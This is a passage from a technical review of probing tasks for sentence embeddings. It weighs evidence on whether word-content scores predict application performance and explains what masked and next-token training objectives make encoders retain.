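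Later studies found much weaker correlations, mostly because they compared different encoders.

### Nine encoders from the original study

The table gives that study's accuracies for a bag of vectors and for eight versions of the BiLSTM with max pooling that differ only in training. SentEval trains a model on the embeddings for STS-B, so the STS-B scores are not raw cosine scores.

| Encoder | Word content | Sentence length | Swapped neighbours | Subject number | STS-B |
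|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of vectors | 91.6 | 66.6 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 70.2 |
| Untrained | 88.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 85.8 | 70.2 |
| Entailment | 87.3 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 80.7 | 76.6 |
| Translation to French | 58.3 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 90.3 | 68.8 |
| Translation to Finnish | 58.3 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 90.3 | 69.5 |
| Translation to German | 56.0 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 90.9 | 68.7 |
| Next sentence | 35.7 | 66.0 | 73.8 | 85.0 | 71.5 |
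| Autoencoder | 17.5 | 99.1 | 71.9 | 87.0 | 55.1 |
| Parsing | 10.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 95.1 | 36.1 |

Across all nine encoders, the rank correlation between word content and STS-B is 0.66. Without the autoencoder and the parsing encoder, it falls to 0.25. Word content separates the two worst encoders from the other seven, but it does not predict the order of those seven well. The next-sentence encoder beats the bag of vectors on STS-B by 1.3 points, although its word-content score is 56 points lower.

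The same thing happens across all 25 encoders in the published tables, which cover three architectures. The correlation is 0.70 for the whole set, but only 0.24 for the 18 encoders that score above 25% on word content.

Sentence-length scores predict STS-B performance better than word-content scores do, but in the opposite direction. The correlation is −0.90 for the nine encoders and −0.83 for the first seven. Conneau and colleagues also found negative correlations between sentence-length scores and performance on most applications. They suggest that an encoder that ignores length has more capacity left for useful features.

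### What each training task kept

The entailment encoder has nearly the same word-content score as the untrained one but a much higher STS-B score. Conneau and colleagues suggest that entailment training preserves shallow word features, which may be more useful in the applications. But the high word-content score depends on max pooling. When the encoder uses the last state instead, it scores only 47.3% on word content but still reaches 74.2 on STS-B, higher than every other encoder in the table except the max-pooled version.

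Training on translation made it easier for probes to recover grammar from sentence vectors, but harder to recover words. A translator has to know whether the subject is singular or plural, because this can change the form of other words in French, German or Finnish. Probe accuracy on subject number rose to about 90%. Word-content accuracy fell by 30 points or more, but the STS-B score fell by less than two.

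The next-sentence encoder has to give its decoder whatever helps predict the next sentence. Whether the current sentence mentions a "dog" or a "hound" probably makes little difference to the next one, which could explain how the encoder does well on similarity with so little readable word content. More training data may also have helped. The next-sentence encoder learned from 30 million sentences, while each translation encoder had about two million and the entailment encoder about one million pairs.

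Word-content accuracy kept rising with each pass through the training data for both the translation and next-sentence encoders. Both still finished far below the untrained encoder, so most of the drop in accuracy must have come early in training.

If the autoencoder does store words in a form that logistic regression cannot read, the simple model that SentEval trains for STS-B would have trouble reading them too. The autoencoder's word-content and STS-B scores would then both be low for the same reason, and the correlation would partly measure how easily simple models can read an encoder's embeddings.

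We can also hold the training task fixed and compare the three architectures: the BiLSTM with max pooling, the BiLSTM with its last state, and the gated convolutional network. Word-content and STS-B scores give the same ranking when the encoders are untrained or trained on entailment, autoencoding or parsing. When the encoders are trained on translation to German, one ranking is the reverse of the other.

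### Eleven published encoders

In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) ran the same probes on a more varied set of encoders. InferSent is a BiLSTM trained on entailment, and Skip-Thought learns to predict the neighbouring sentences. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is a Google model trained on several tasks. One version averages word vectors before further processing, and another uses a transformer. The p-mean method joins several kinds of averages of several kinds of word vectors. The last column of the table is the mean over five older STS datasets, which use raw cosines.

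| Encoder | Coordinates | Word content | STS-B, trained model | Older STS, raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-mean | 3,600 | 98.9 | 72 | 60 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 95.2 | 77 | 65 |
| Average of fastText vectors | 300 | 91.1 | 70 | 63 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 300 | 90.2 | 64 | 62 |
| Average of ELMo, all layers, smaller corpus | 3,072 | 89.9 | 65 | 60 |
| Average of ELMo, all layers, larger corpus | 3,072 | 88.9 | 67 | 60 |
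| Average of GloVe vectors | 300 | 88.7 | 65 | 53 |
| Skip-Thought | 4,800 | 79.6 | 75 | 42 |
| Average of ELMo, top layer | 1,024 | 72.8 | 62 | 59 |
| USE, averaging | 512 | 60.1 | 76 | 66 |
| USE, transformer | 512 | 54.2 | 78 | 69 |

The transformer version of USE has the lowest word-content score and the highest similarity scores. Across all eleven encoders, word content has a rank correlation of −0.12 with STS-B and about zero with the older datasets. Without the two USE encoders, the correlation with STS-B rises to 0.49. Removing two encoders had the opposite effect in Conneau and colleagues' results, where it eliminated most of a positive correlation.

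Skip-Thought scores 79.6% on word content, compared with 35.7% for Conneau and colleagues' next-sentence encoder, although the two have similar training tasks and STS-B scores. Skip-Thought's embeddings are more than four times as large, which may make it easier for a probe to identify the words in a sentence.

Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, correlated scores on all ten probes with scores on nine application tasks, using results from Perone and colleagues. Word content had the lowest average correlation, 0.04, and sentence length the highest, 0.83. They write that, taken at face value, this may mean the applications test superficial features more than meaning.

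However, sentence-length scores correlated negatively with performance on most applications in Conneau and colleagues' study, so storing length probably does not itself improve performance. More likely, the encoders with high length scores happen to be good ones in one set and bad ones in the other. In Perone and colleagues' set, the two ELMo encoders that use all layers have the highest length scores and also do very well on several classification tasks. In Conneau and colleagues' set, length is easiest to read from autoencoders and parsing encoders, which are poor at most applications.

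### Rebuilding sentences instead of naming words

Kerscher and Eger (2020), in *Vec2Sent*, compared word content with a more demanding test. For each of nine encoders, they trained a decoder on 1.4 million news sentences to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding. They measured how often the decoder reproduced a test sentence exactly, and how often it produced the right words in any order.

Word content was the weakest predictor of the encoders' performance on 14 application tasks. Its correlation with task performance averaged 0.23 and was as low as −0.09 for one task. The correlation for exact reproduction averaged 0.59 and was never below 0.38.

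Three of the encoders show why the two tests can disagree:

| Encoder | Right words, any order | Exact sentence | Rank on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 43.2% | 15.2% | 7 |
| InferSent | 23.2% | 21.2% | 3 |
| SBERT | 3.5% | 3.3% | 1 |

The decoder was best at recovering the right words from averaged word vectors, but it often put them in the wrong order. It could rarely reconstruct a sentence exactly from the embeddings of SBERT, a version of BERT trained on sentence pairs, yet SBERT did best on the applications. When one input contained "i 'm not sure", the decoder's sentence from the averaged vectors kept most of the words but said "i 'm sure". From SBERT's embedding, it wrote "i don 't know", which is much closer in meaning. Averaged vectors would get a higher word-content score than SBERT, especially since the standard word list does not include "not".

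Kerscher and Eger's best predictor was the share of sentences with the right words that also had them in the right order, with an average correlation of 0.69. This figure is doubtful because, for three of the nine encoders, the published share does not match the two percentages it should be calculated from. For LASER, a multilingual translation encoder, the published share is 96.5%, but the percentages give 55%. Ranking the encoders by published share gives a correlation of 0.75 with their overall ranking on the applications. The correlation drops to 0.50 when the shares are recalculated, about the same as for exact reproduction.

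Kerscher and Eger acknowledge that their word-content result contradicts that of Conneau and colleagues, and suggest that the choice of encoders may play an important role.

### Four languages

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested whether probe scores relate to application scores in the same way in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They used seven encoders and three applications: sentiment analysis, question classification, and deciding whether a sentence argues for or against something. They found little systematic correlation between probe and application scores across the four languages, though word-content scores correlated positively with sentiment scores in every language except Georgian.

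It is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the languages themselves. For Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the word-content probe had only 30 words to choose from instead of 1,000. The sentiment datasets also differed. The Georgian labels came from emojis in tweets, which may not always match the sentiment of the text. For the other two applications, Eger and colleagues used machine-translated data for the non-English languages, and the translations were much less accurate for Georgian than for Turkish or Russian.

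Because they had only seven encoders, they accepted correlations with p-values up to 0.2. At that threshold, about one in five unrelated pairs of scores will appear to be correlated. Across three applications and four languages, a probe with no predictive value would therefore produce two or three apparent correlations on average. The results for word content and sentiment are only slightly stronger evidence than these chance correlations would be.

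The best predictor across languages was a new probe for whether the subject and verb agree, as in "they work" but not "they works". Scores on this probe correlated positively with performance in seven of the 12 combinations of language and application, though in English they did not correlate with performance on sentiment or question classification.

### Sentence embeddings inside a larger model

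In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) tested more recent encoders in a different kind of application. They froze seven encoders from the BERT family and used each to turn every sentence of a text into an embedding. A new transformer with about 86 million parameters then learned to perform a task from the sequence of embeddings, without receiving the words themselves.

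There were three kinds of task. The first was to put the shuffled sentences of a story or a scientific abstract back in order. The second was to label each sentence of an abstract by its role, such as background, method or result. The third was to decide whether a premise of several sentences entails a hypothesis.

The seven encoders included ordinary BERT and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. Others, including SBERT and SimCSE, had further training on sentence pairs, which generally improves MTEB scores. But on the new tasks, the average of ordinary BERT's token embeddings matched or beat the embeddings from SBERT and SimCSE. SciBERT also did better than its sentence-pair version on every new task, despite a lower MTEB score.

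Sancheti and colleagues then correlated the encoders' accuracy on these tasks with three benchmark scores: the average on SentEval's ten probing tasks, the average on the English MTEB tasks that gave stable results, and the score on DiscoEval, which tests whether embeddings capture how sentences fit together in a text. They also trained decoders to rebuild sentences from the embeddings, and scored the rebuilt sentences on different kinds of similarity to the originals.

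| Score | Ordering, stories | Entailment | Ordering, abstracts | Sentence roles, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval probes | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DiscoEval | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| MTEB | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| Rebuilding: similar vectors (BERTScore) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Rebuilding: matching phrases (BLEU) | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Rebuilding: matching word pairs (ROUGE-2) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
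| Rebuilding: matching words (ROUGE-1) | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Word content is only one of the ten probes averaged in the SentEval row, so that row is weak evidence about it. The last row, ROUGE-1, comes closer because it measures how many individual words the decoder recovered, in any order. It has the lowest correlation of the four rebuilding measures on every task. BERTScore, which compares contextual vectors and so gives credit for words with similar meanings, has the highest. Kerscher and Eger also found that a measure based on BERT's vectors predicted application scores better than BLEU did.

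Seven encoders are too few to establish a negative relationship from the −0.53 correlation for MTEB. The correlation also partly reflects the tasks' subject matter. SBERT, whose extra training was on general text, did worst on the scientific tasks but came much closer to the other encoders on the general ones.

Sancheti and colleagues suggest that encoders with less specialised training remain more adaptable to new tasks. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher make a similar point about MTEB, where encoders trained on labelled data score higher on average but less evenly, possibly because their embeddings fit the training task too closely. The scoring method could also contribute, since MTEB uses raw similarities for many of its tasks and the new transformer does not.

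Sancheti and colleagues also kept the encoder fixed and changed only the layer and the pooling. With ordinary BERT, SentEval's correlations with the four tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, and MTEB's from 0.11 to 0.53. Probes thus appear to be a better guide for choosing among versions of one encoder than among encoders with different training.

### Why the results differ

**Tasks that need little beyond the words.** On several of the applications that Conneau and colleagues used, a bag of vectors does almost as well as the best of their 24 other encoders:

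| Application | Bag of vectors | Best of 24 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| Paraphrase detection | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| SICK entailment | 78.9 | 84.5 |
| STS-B | 70.2 | 76.6 |
| Question type | 83.4 | 91.2 |

When a task can be done almost entirely from the words in a sentence, an encoder that makes those words hard to recover has a disadvantage, so word-content scores will correlate with performance. The correlation should be weaker on tasks that need more than the words, such as putting sentences in order, and when nearly all the encoders make enough word content recoverable. In Perone and colleagues' set of encoders, the lowest word-content score is 54.2%, and most are close to 90%.

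Larger embeddings can raise both word-content and application scores, so the two can correlate even if word content does not help with the applications. In 2019, Eger and colleagues trained word2vec vectors of different sizes and found that averaging larger vectors gave better results on six applications. At equal size, USE had little or no advantage over these averages. None of the correlations above adjust for size, which ranges from 300 to 4,800 coordinates in Perone and colleagues' set.

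**Small numbers of encoders.** If two scores are unrelated, their Spearman correlation over $n$ encoders still varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If there is no true correlation, the standard error is 0.41 for seven encoders, 0.35 for nine, 0.32 for eleven and 0.16 for 40. A correlation needs to be about twice its standard error to be clearly different from zero, so neither the 0.23 in *Vec2Sent* nor the −0.12 for Perone and colleagues' encoders rules out a moderate positive relationship. Conneau and colleagues' result is much less likely to be due to chance. But their encoders all start from the same fastText vectors, and many share an architecture or a training task, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent encoders would.

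Standardising the embeddings can also change the ranking of encoders. In the 2019 study, Eger and colleagues did this for nine encoders and then scaled every embedding to the same length. On STS-B with raw cosines, averaged GloVe vectors rose from 0.41 to 0.62, while USE stayed at 0.70. The gap between the best and worst encoders shrank from 29 points to nine, and the encoder Sent2Vec overtook USE.

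A probe's correlation with performance on other tasks cannot be stable if its ranking of encoders changes greatly with the choice of probing classifier. In 2020, Eger and colleagues compared the encoder rankings that different classifiers produced on nine probing tasks. The rankings from logistic regression and a small neural network mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.79. The average was only 0.20 for logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier.

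Comparing the layers of a single model reduces the differences in training and architecture that complicate comparisons between encoders. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. At every layer, they ran a token-identity probe on the token vectors and tested the sentence embeddings on MTEB.

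Tokens were easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output. MTEB scores for classification, retrieval and STS also tended to dip or level off around the middle, but they were highest in the last few layers. Token accuracy and MTEB scores therefore declined together over part of the network, but they peaked at opposite ends of it.

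## What masked language modelling makes an encoder keep

BERT and its relatives learn by masked language modelling (MLM), which is predicting the original words where the input has been hidden or altered. This trains the vector at each token's position to identify the word that belongs there. MLM does not directly train the pooled sentence embedding, so the embedding's content depends largely on which vectors are pooled.

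### BERT's objective, step by step

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training procedure chooses 15% of the tokens in each text at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has, on average, 120 masks, 15 random substitutes and 15 chosen tokens left unchanged. The other 850 tokens provide context, but the model does not have to predict them.

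BERT processes the altered text $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ and produces a final vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each position $i$. The output layer has a vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ and a constant $b_w$ for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It scores a token by a dot product and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}, i) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(\mathbf{e}_v \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b_v)}$$

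(In BERT's code, a small extra layer transforms $\mathbf{h}_i$ before the dot product.) The softmax formula is the same as in the 1,000-word probe, but with a larger vocabulary and a token's vector in place of the sentence embedding. BERT's output layer is in effect a token-identity probe trained together with the encoder.

The cross-entropy loss averages over the set $C$ of chosen positions, where $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$:

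$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}, i)$$

If a mask hides "bit" in "the dog bit the man" and the model gives "bit" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. The loss is low only when the final vector at that position has a higher dot product with the right word's vector than with almost all other words' vectors.

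### Why visible tokens keep their identity

At a masked position, the final vector has to identify the missing word. Because training also replaces some chosen tokens with random ones and leaves others unchanged, the final vector has to identify the original word at visible tokens too. When "dog" appears in the input, nothing indicates whether that position was chosen for prediction or whether "dog" is the original word.

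The position affects the loss only if the procedure chose it, and then a visible token is equally likely to be unchanged or random. Let $p$ be the probability of "dog" judging from the context alone. A random substitute is "dog" only once in 30,000 times, so the odds that a visible "dog" is the original word are

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/30{,}000} = \frac{30{,}000\,p}{1-p}$$

If the context gives "dog" a 1% chance and the model must predict a position where "dog" is visible, the odds are about 300 to 1 that "dog" is the original word. The visible word is therefore the best prediction unless the context makes it extremely unlikely. Devlin and colleagues argue less formally that the model must keep a representation of every input token because the input does not show which words must be predicted. The loss includes predictions for only about 30 of every 880 visible tokens, but these add up to more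 than a billion over BERT's training.

Devlin and colleagues also tried replacing all the chosen tokens with masks, so the loss no longer covered any visible word. When they used BERT's frozen vectors to find names in text, the score fell from 94.9 to 94.0. When they fine-tuned the whole model on entailment, accuracy hardly changed (84.3% against 84.2%). The drop for frozen vectors is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because they joined the vectors from the last four layers, and the lower of these layers could still identify the word.

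### What the loss leaves out

Each term of the MLM loss concerns a single position. The pooled embedding does not appear in it, and no term compares two sentences. The loss does not even determine the cosine similarity between embeddings. Suppose we replace every final vector $\mathbf{h}$ with $A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $\mathbf{c}$ a fixed offset. The output layer can cancel the change by using new word vectors and constants:

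$$\mathbf{e}'_w = (A^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{e}_w, \qquad b'_w = b_w - \mathbf{e}'_w \cdot \mathbf{c}$$

$$\mathbf{e}'_w \cdot (A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}) + b'_w = \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_w$$

The predictions and the loss stay the same, but the mean-pooled embedding changes from $\mathbf{s}$ to $A\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}$. In the earlier three-coordinate example, a change of this kind put the paraphrase ahead of the distractor. Two encoders could therefore fill in masked words equally well and still rank sentence pairs differently. In practice, the architecture and the optimiser make some scalings more likely than others, but the MLM loss does not steer training towards one that suits sentence similarity.

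BERT's original training did include a second loss, next-sentence prediction. Each input consists of two passages. Half the time the second passage follows the first in the source text, and half the time it comes from somewhere else in the corpus. A classifier reads the final CLS vector and predicts which is the case. The total loss is the sum

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + L_{\text{NSP}}$$

and only the second term uses the final CLS vector.

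Next sentence prediction requires the CLS vector to hold little information. The task has two possible answers, and a random passage will usually be about a different subject, so the topic alone must often be enough to choose between them. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy. Self-attention also mixes the two passages before the classifier uses the CLS vector, so the vector describes the pair rather than a single sentence. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". The CLS vector's very low STS-B score supports the warning.

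In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) later tested whether next-sentence prediction was useful by training BERT-sized models with and without it, then fine-tuning them on several tasks. Without it, and with each input drawn from a single document, entailment accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7% and accuracy on school reading-comprehension questions from 64.2% to 65.6%. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing the task hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have dropped the loss while keeping the paired input format. All these comparisons fine-tune the model, so they are weak evidence about frozen embeddings. They did lead Liu and colleagues to train RoBERTa without next-sentence prediction, so its final CLS vector plays no part in its training loss.

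### Word identity from layer to layer

The loss acts on the final layer, and the layers below are free to hold whatever helps to produce its predictions. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran SentEval's ten probing tasks on the CLS vector at each of BERT-base's twelve layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy on five of them:

| Layer | Word content | Sentence length | Swapped neighbouring words | Tense | Out-of-place word |
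|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 93.9 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 94.2 | 74.4 | 87.6 | 59.0 |
| 8 | 51.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 62.1 |
| 11 | 42.8 | 73.9 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 64.4 |
| 12 | 49.1 | 69.5 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 65.2 |

The CLS token enters the network with the same vector for every sentence, so at layer 1 its only information about the sentence comes from one round of self-attention. The word-content score peaks at layer 4, then falls by 27 points and recovers slightly at the end. Over the same layers, the probe for swapped words improves from chance to about 87%. Anyone choosing a layer by its word-content score would pick layer 4, where the swapped-word probe scores 12 points lower than at the top layer.

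An untrained BERT scored at most 0.5% on word content at every layer, so almost all the word content that a probe can read from the CLS vector comes from training. By contrast, the untrained BiLSTM with max pooling scored 88.8%. On sentence length, the untrained BERT scored about 91% at layer 12, 21 points higher than the trained one.

Other information becomes harder to read from the last layers. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, predicted 68 properties of sentences from BERT's CLS vector, including length, the mix of parts of speech and the depth of the grammatical tree. The average score was lower in the last layers, and it tended to fall further when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise a writer's native language.

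The CLS vector shows what has reached one special position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) examine the positions of the words themselves in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers on the same text with three objectives: MLM, next-token prediction and translation. They then collected the vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about its token.

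In the translation model, token identity declined only a little from layer to layer. In the next-token model, it declined steeply from the bottom layer to the top. In the MLM model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. A second measure, the share of a vector's nearest neighbours that belong to the same word, showed much the same pattern.

The recovery is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which processing cannot add information about the input, because the inequality applies to all of a layer's vectors taken together. As Voita and colleagues point out, a single token's vector can regain information about its word from the surrounding tokens. Both of their measures also depend on distances between vectors, so part of the change may be in how strongly the vectors express token identity rather than in whether they contain it.

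When Voita and colleagues replaced tokens at random, as MLM training does, the upper layers held less information about the token in the input and more about the token it had replaced. The final vector therefore identifies the word the model expects at that position, which in ordinary text is nearly always the word that is there.

Linear probes on larger models do not show the same recovery. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for two properties of a word: its lexeme, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes for the lexeme in English:

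| Model | Training objective | Coordinates | First layer | Middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked tokens | 768 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| BERT-large | Masked tokens | 1,024 | 89.6 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Detecting replaced tokens | 1,024 | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 small | Next token | 768 | 84.0 | 67.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Next token | 1,600 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
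| Qwen2.5-7B | Next token | 3,584 | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Next token | 4,096 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

BERT-base's accuracy falls at every depth in the published table, including the last quarter of the network, where Voita and colleagues' results suggest it should rise. The two studies differ in the size of the models, the words chosen and the method of measurement. Some of the rebuilding may also happen in BERT's extra output layer, after the last vector that Li and Subramani probed.

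DeBERTa-v3 has the lowest accuracy, possibly because of its training objective. The model learns to detect which tokens in a text are replacements, so it outputs a yes or no for each token, and its final vectors do not have to contain enough information to identify the word.

Inflection remains easy to read at every depth, with accuracy between about 91% and 98% for all seven models in the table. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison with lexemes is uneven, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare lexemes cause most of the errors. This could explain why lexeme accuracy is lower, but not why it falls across layers, since the words are the same at each one.

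They also report near-zero selectivity for lexemes, and infer that the early layers' high accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But the objection to control tasks for word-content probes applies here too, so we should expect low selectivity even if the vectors encoded word identity perfectly.

Lexeme accuracy also falls with depth in languages other than English, but the size of the drop varies. Averaged over the models tested in each language, accuracy fell from about 95% to 25% in Turkish, but was still 60% to 80% in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Turkish words take many forms, so a probe has fewer examples of each.

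Li and Subramani also probed two next-token models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, at several stages of training. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and tended to decline as it continued. Much as with the LSTM encoders, a probe can find it easier to recover words from a model that has learned less.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much of MLM's success depends on word order. They trained RoBERTa-base models from scratch on altered versions of 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In one version, they shuffled the words within every sentence so that none stayed in its original place. In another, they shuffled the words but kept some runs of four together. For a third, they generated the same amount of text by drawing each word at random according to its frequency, so the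 words around a mask gave no clue to the hidden word.

They then froze the encoders and ran SentEval's probes on the final layer, with the probe sentences in their normal order. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

| Pretraining text | Word content | Swapped neighbouring words | Swapped clauses | Tense | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 31.8 | 81.8 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 75.9 |
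| Shuffled, some four-word runs kept | 57.8 | 76.1 | 61.3 | 88.3 | 83.0 |
| Fully shuffled | 64.0 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 87.9 | 83.4 |
| Words drawn at random | 36.6 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 68.5 | 66.6 |

The encoder trained only on shuffled English sentences has twice the word-content score of the one trained on sentences in their normal order. A likely reason is that nearby words in normal text give strong clues to a hidden word. In shuffled text, the only clues are which words share the sentence, so gathering information about all of them helps the model more. Random text has neither kind of clue, which fits the much lower score in the last row.

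Training on normal word order adds 23 points on swapped neighbours and 14 on swapped clauses, the two tasks that depend on order, but nothing on tense or object number. The words of a sentence are usually enough to predict tense and object number, as the results for averaged fastText vectors also suggested, so a high score on these tasks is poor evidence that an encoder represents grammatical structure.

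Sinha and colleagues confirmed this with a test that trains no classifier. They took sentences where another noun stands between the subject and the verb, masked the verb, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to its singular and plural forms. The normal encoder gave the correct form the higher probability 91.2% of the time. The fully shuffled encoder did so 59.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although its SentEval score for the number of the subject was almost the same as the normal encoder's (83.5% against 85.1%).

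Fine-tuning hid most of the difference. On six language-understanding tasks and PAWS, a paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words, the fully shuffled encoder's accuracy averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one's. The gap was wider on another task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, but scores there varied greatly between runs. On PAWS, the fully shuffled encoder reached 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normal encoder and 58.6% for the one trained on random words. The fine-tuning text was in normal order, so the model could learn what it needed about order then. An encoder whose frozen embeddings are compared by cosine similarity gets no such further training.

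### Next-token models as encoders

Most large embedding models of 2025 and 2026 are built on models that learned by next-token prediction. The loss for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log P(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The output layer has the same form as in MLM, but the final vector at "dog" in "the dog bit the man" has to predict "bit". The loss doesn't require that vector to identify "dog" as well. Like MLM, this objective has no term for a pooled vector or for the similarity of two sentences, and the argument about $A$ and $\mathbf{c}$ applies to it unchanged.

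Next-token models should therefore discard the current word in their last layers, as Voita and colleagues found in their small model. The lexeme results are less clear. At 768 coordinates, GPT-2 small ends with 53.0% and BERT-base with 50.7%, so the objective seems to make little difference. But the large next-token models end at 75% or more.

The size of the vectors may account for much of this. Among the next-token models in Li and Subramani's English results, last-layer accuracy rises from 53% at 768 coordinates to 61% at 1,600, 73% at 2,304 and 75% to 79% at 3,584 or more. Vectors with more coordinates can hold more properties without mixing them up, as with averages of random vectors, and they also give a linear probe more weights. The amount of training text explains the pattern less well. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B have the same number of coordinates and reach 77.2% and 74.9% at the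 last layer, although Llama had about 50 times as much training text. One exception is Goldfish, a small model that reaches 65% after training on very little text.

A newer study also found the current word in the final layer of a next-token model. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained probes to predict how two nouns are related, for instance that one names a broader category than the other, as "animal" does for "dog". They then removed either the word itself or its correct context from the vectors and measured the loss in the probe's score. For broader categories, the average losses were:

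| Model | Training objective | Score with everything | Loss without the word | Loss without the right context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | Masked tokens | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Next token | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The scores are F1 values (a balance of precision and recall) minus a probe's score on random vectors, so neither model encodes these relations well. But the word matters more in LLaMA's vectors and the context more in ModernBERT's. This may be partly because ModernBERT can use the words on both sides of a mask to work out what is hidden, while LLaMA can use only the words before the one it is predicting. The models also differ greatly in size, so Cao and colleagues have not isolated the effect of the training objective.

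For a sentence embedding, the choice of which token's vector to use, or how to pool the vectors, matters as much as what each vector contains. A next-token model processes text from left to right, so its vector for "dog" is the same in "the dog bit the man" and "the dog ran away". Only the vectors for later tokens can reflect that the dog bit someone.

Mean pooling includes every token's own vector, so the words should be comparatively easy to read from the average. But it also includes early vectors, which the model produced before processing most of the sentence. The first of five words can influence all five vectors, while the last can influence only one. Some encoders compensate by giving later tokens more weight, for example 1/15 for the first of five tokens and 5/15 for the last.

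The last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, but it is trained to predict the next word, which after a full stop is the first word of another sentence. The individual words so far may matter less for this than the subject and direction of the text. Conneau and colleagues' next-sentence encoder was trained on a related task, and it scored low on word content (35.7%) but well on STS-B. Some developers prompt the model for the sentence's meaning in one word, so that the last vector has to predict a word that sums up the sentence.

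Neither choice makes up for the lack of any training on similarity, as the low STS-B scores of Wagh and Singh's Mamba embeddings suggest.

### Forcing information through the sentence vector

One way to make MLM train the sentence vector is to add a task that the model cannot do without it. *RetroMAE* (2022) uses an encoder with the dimensions of BERT-base, which processes a text with 15% to 30% of its tokens masked. Its final CLS vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the sentence embedding. A decoder then receives this embedding, together with a second copy of the text that has a different and much heavier mask, and has to reconstruct the original. According to *RetroMAE v2* (2022), the second mask hides 50% to 90% of the tokens, and the encoder keeps its ordinary MLM loss. The total is then

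$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} - \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid \mathbf{h}, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{dec}})$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{dec}}$ is the heavily masked copy and the sum runs over the tokens that the decoder has to reconstruct.

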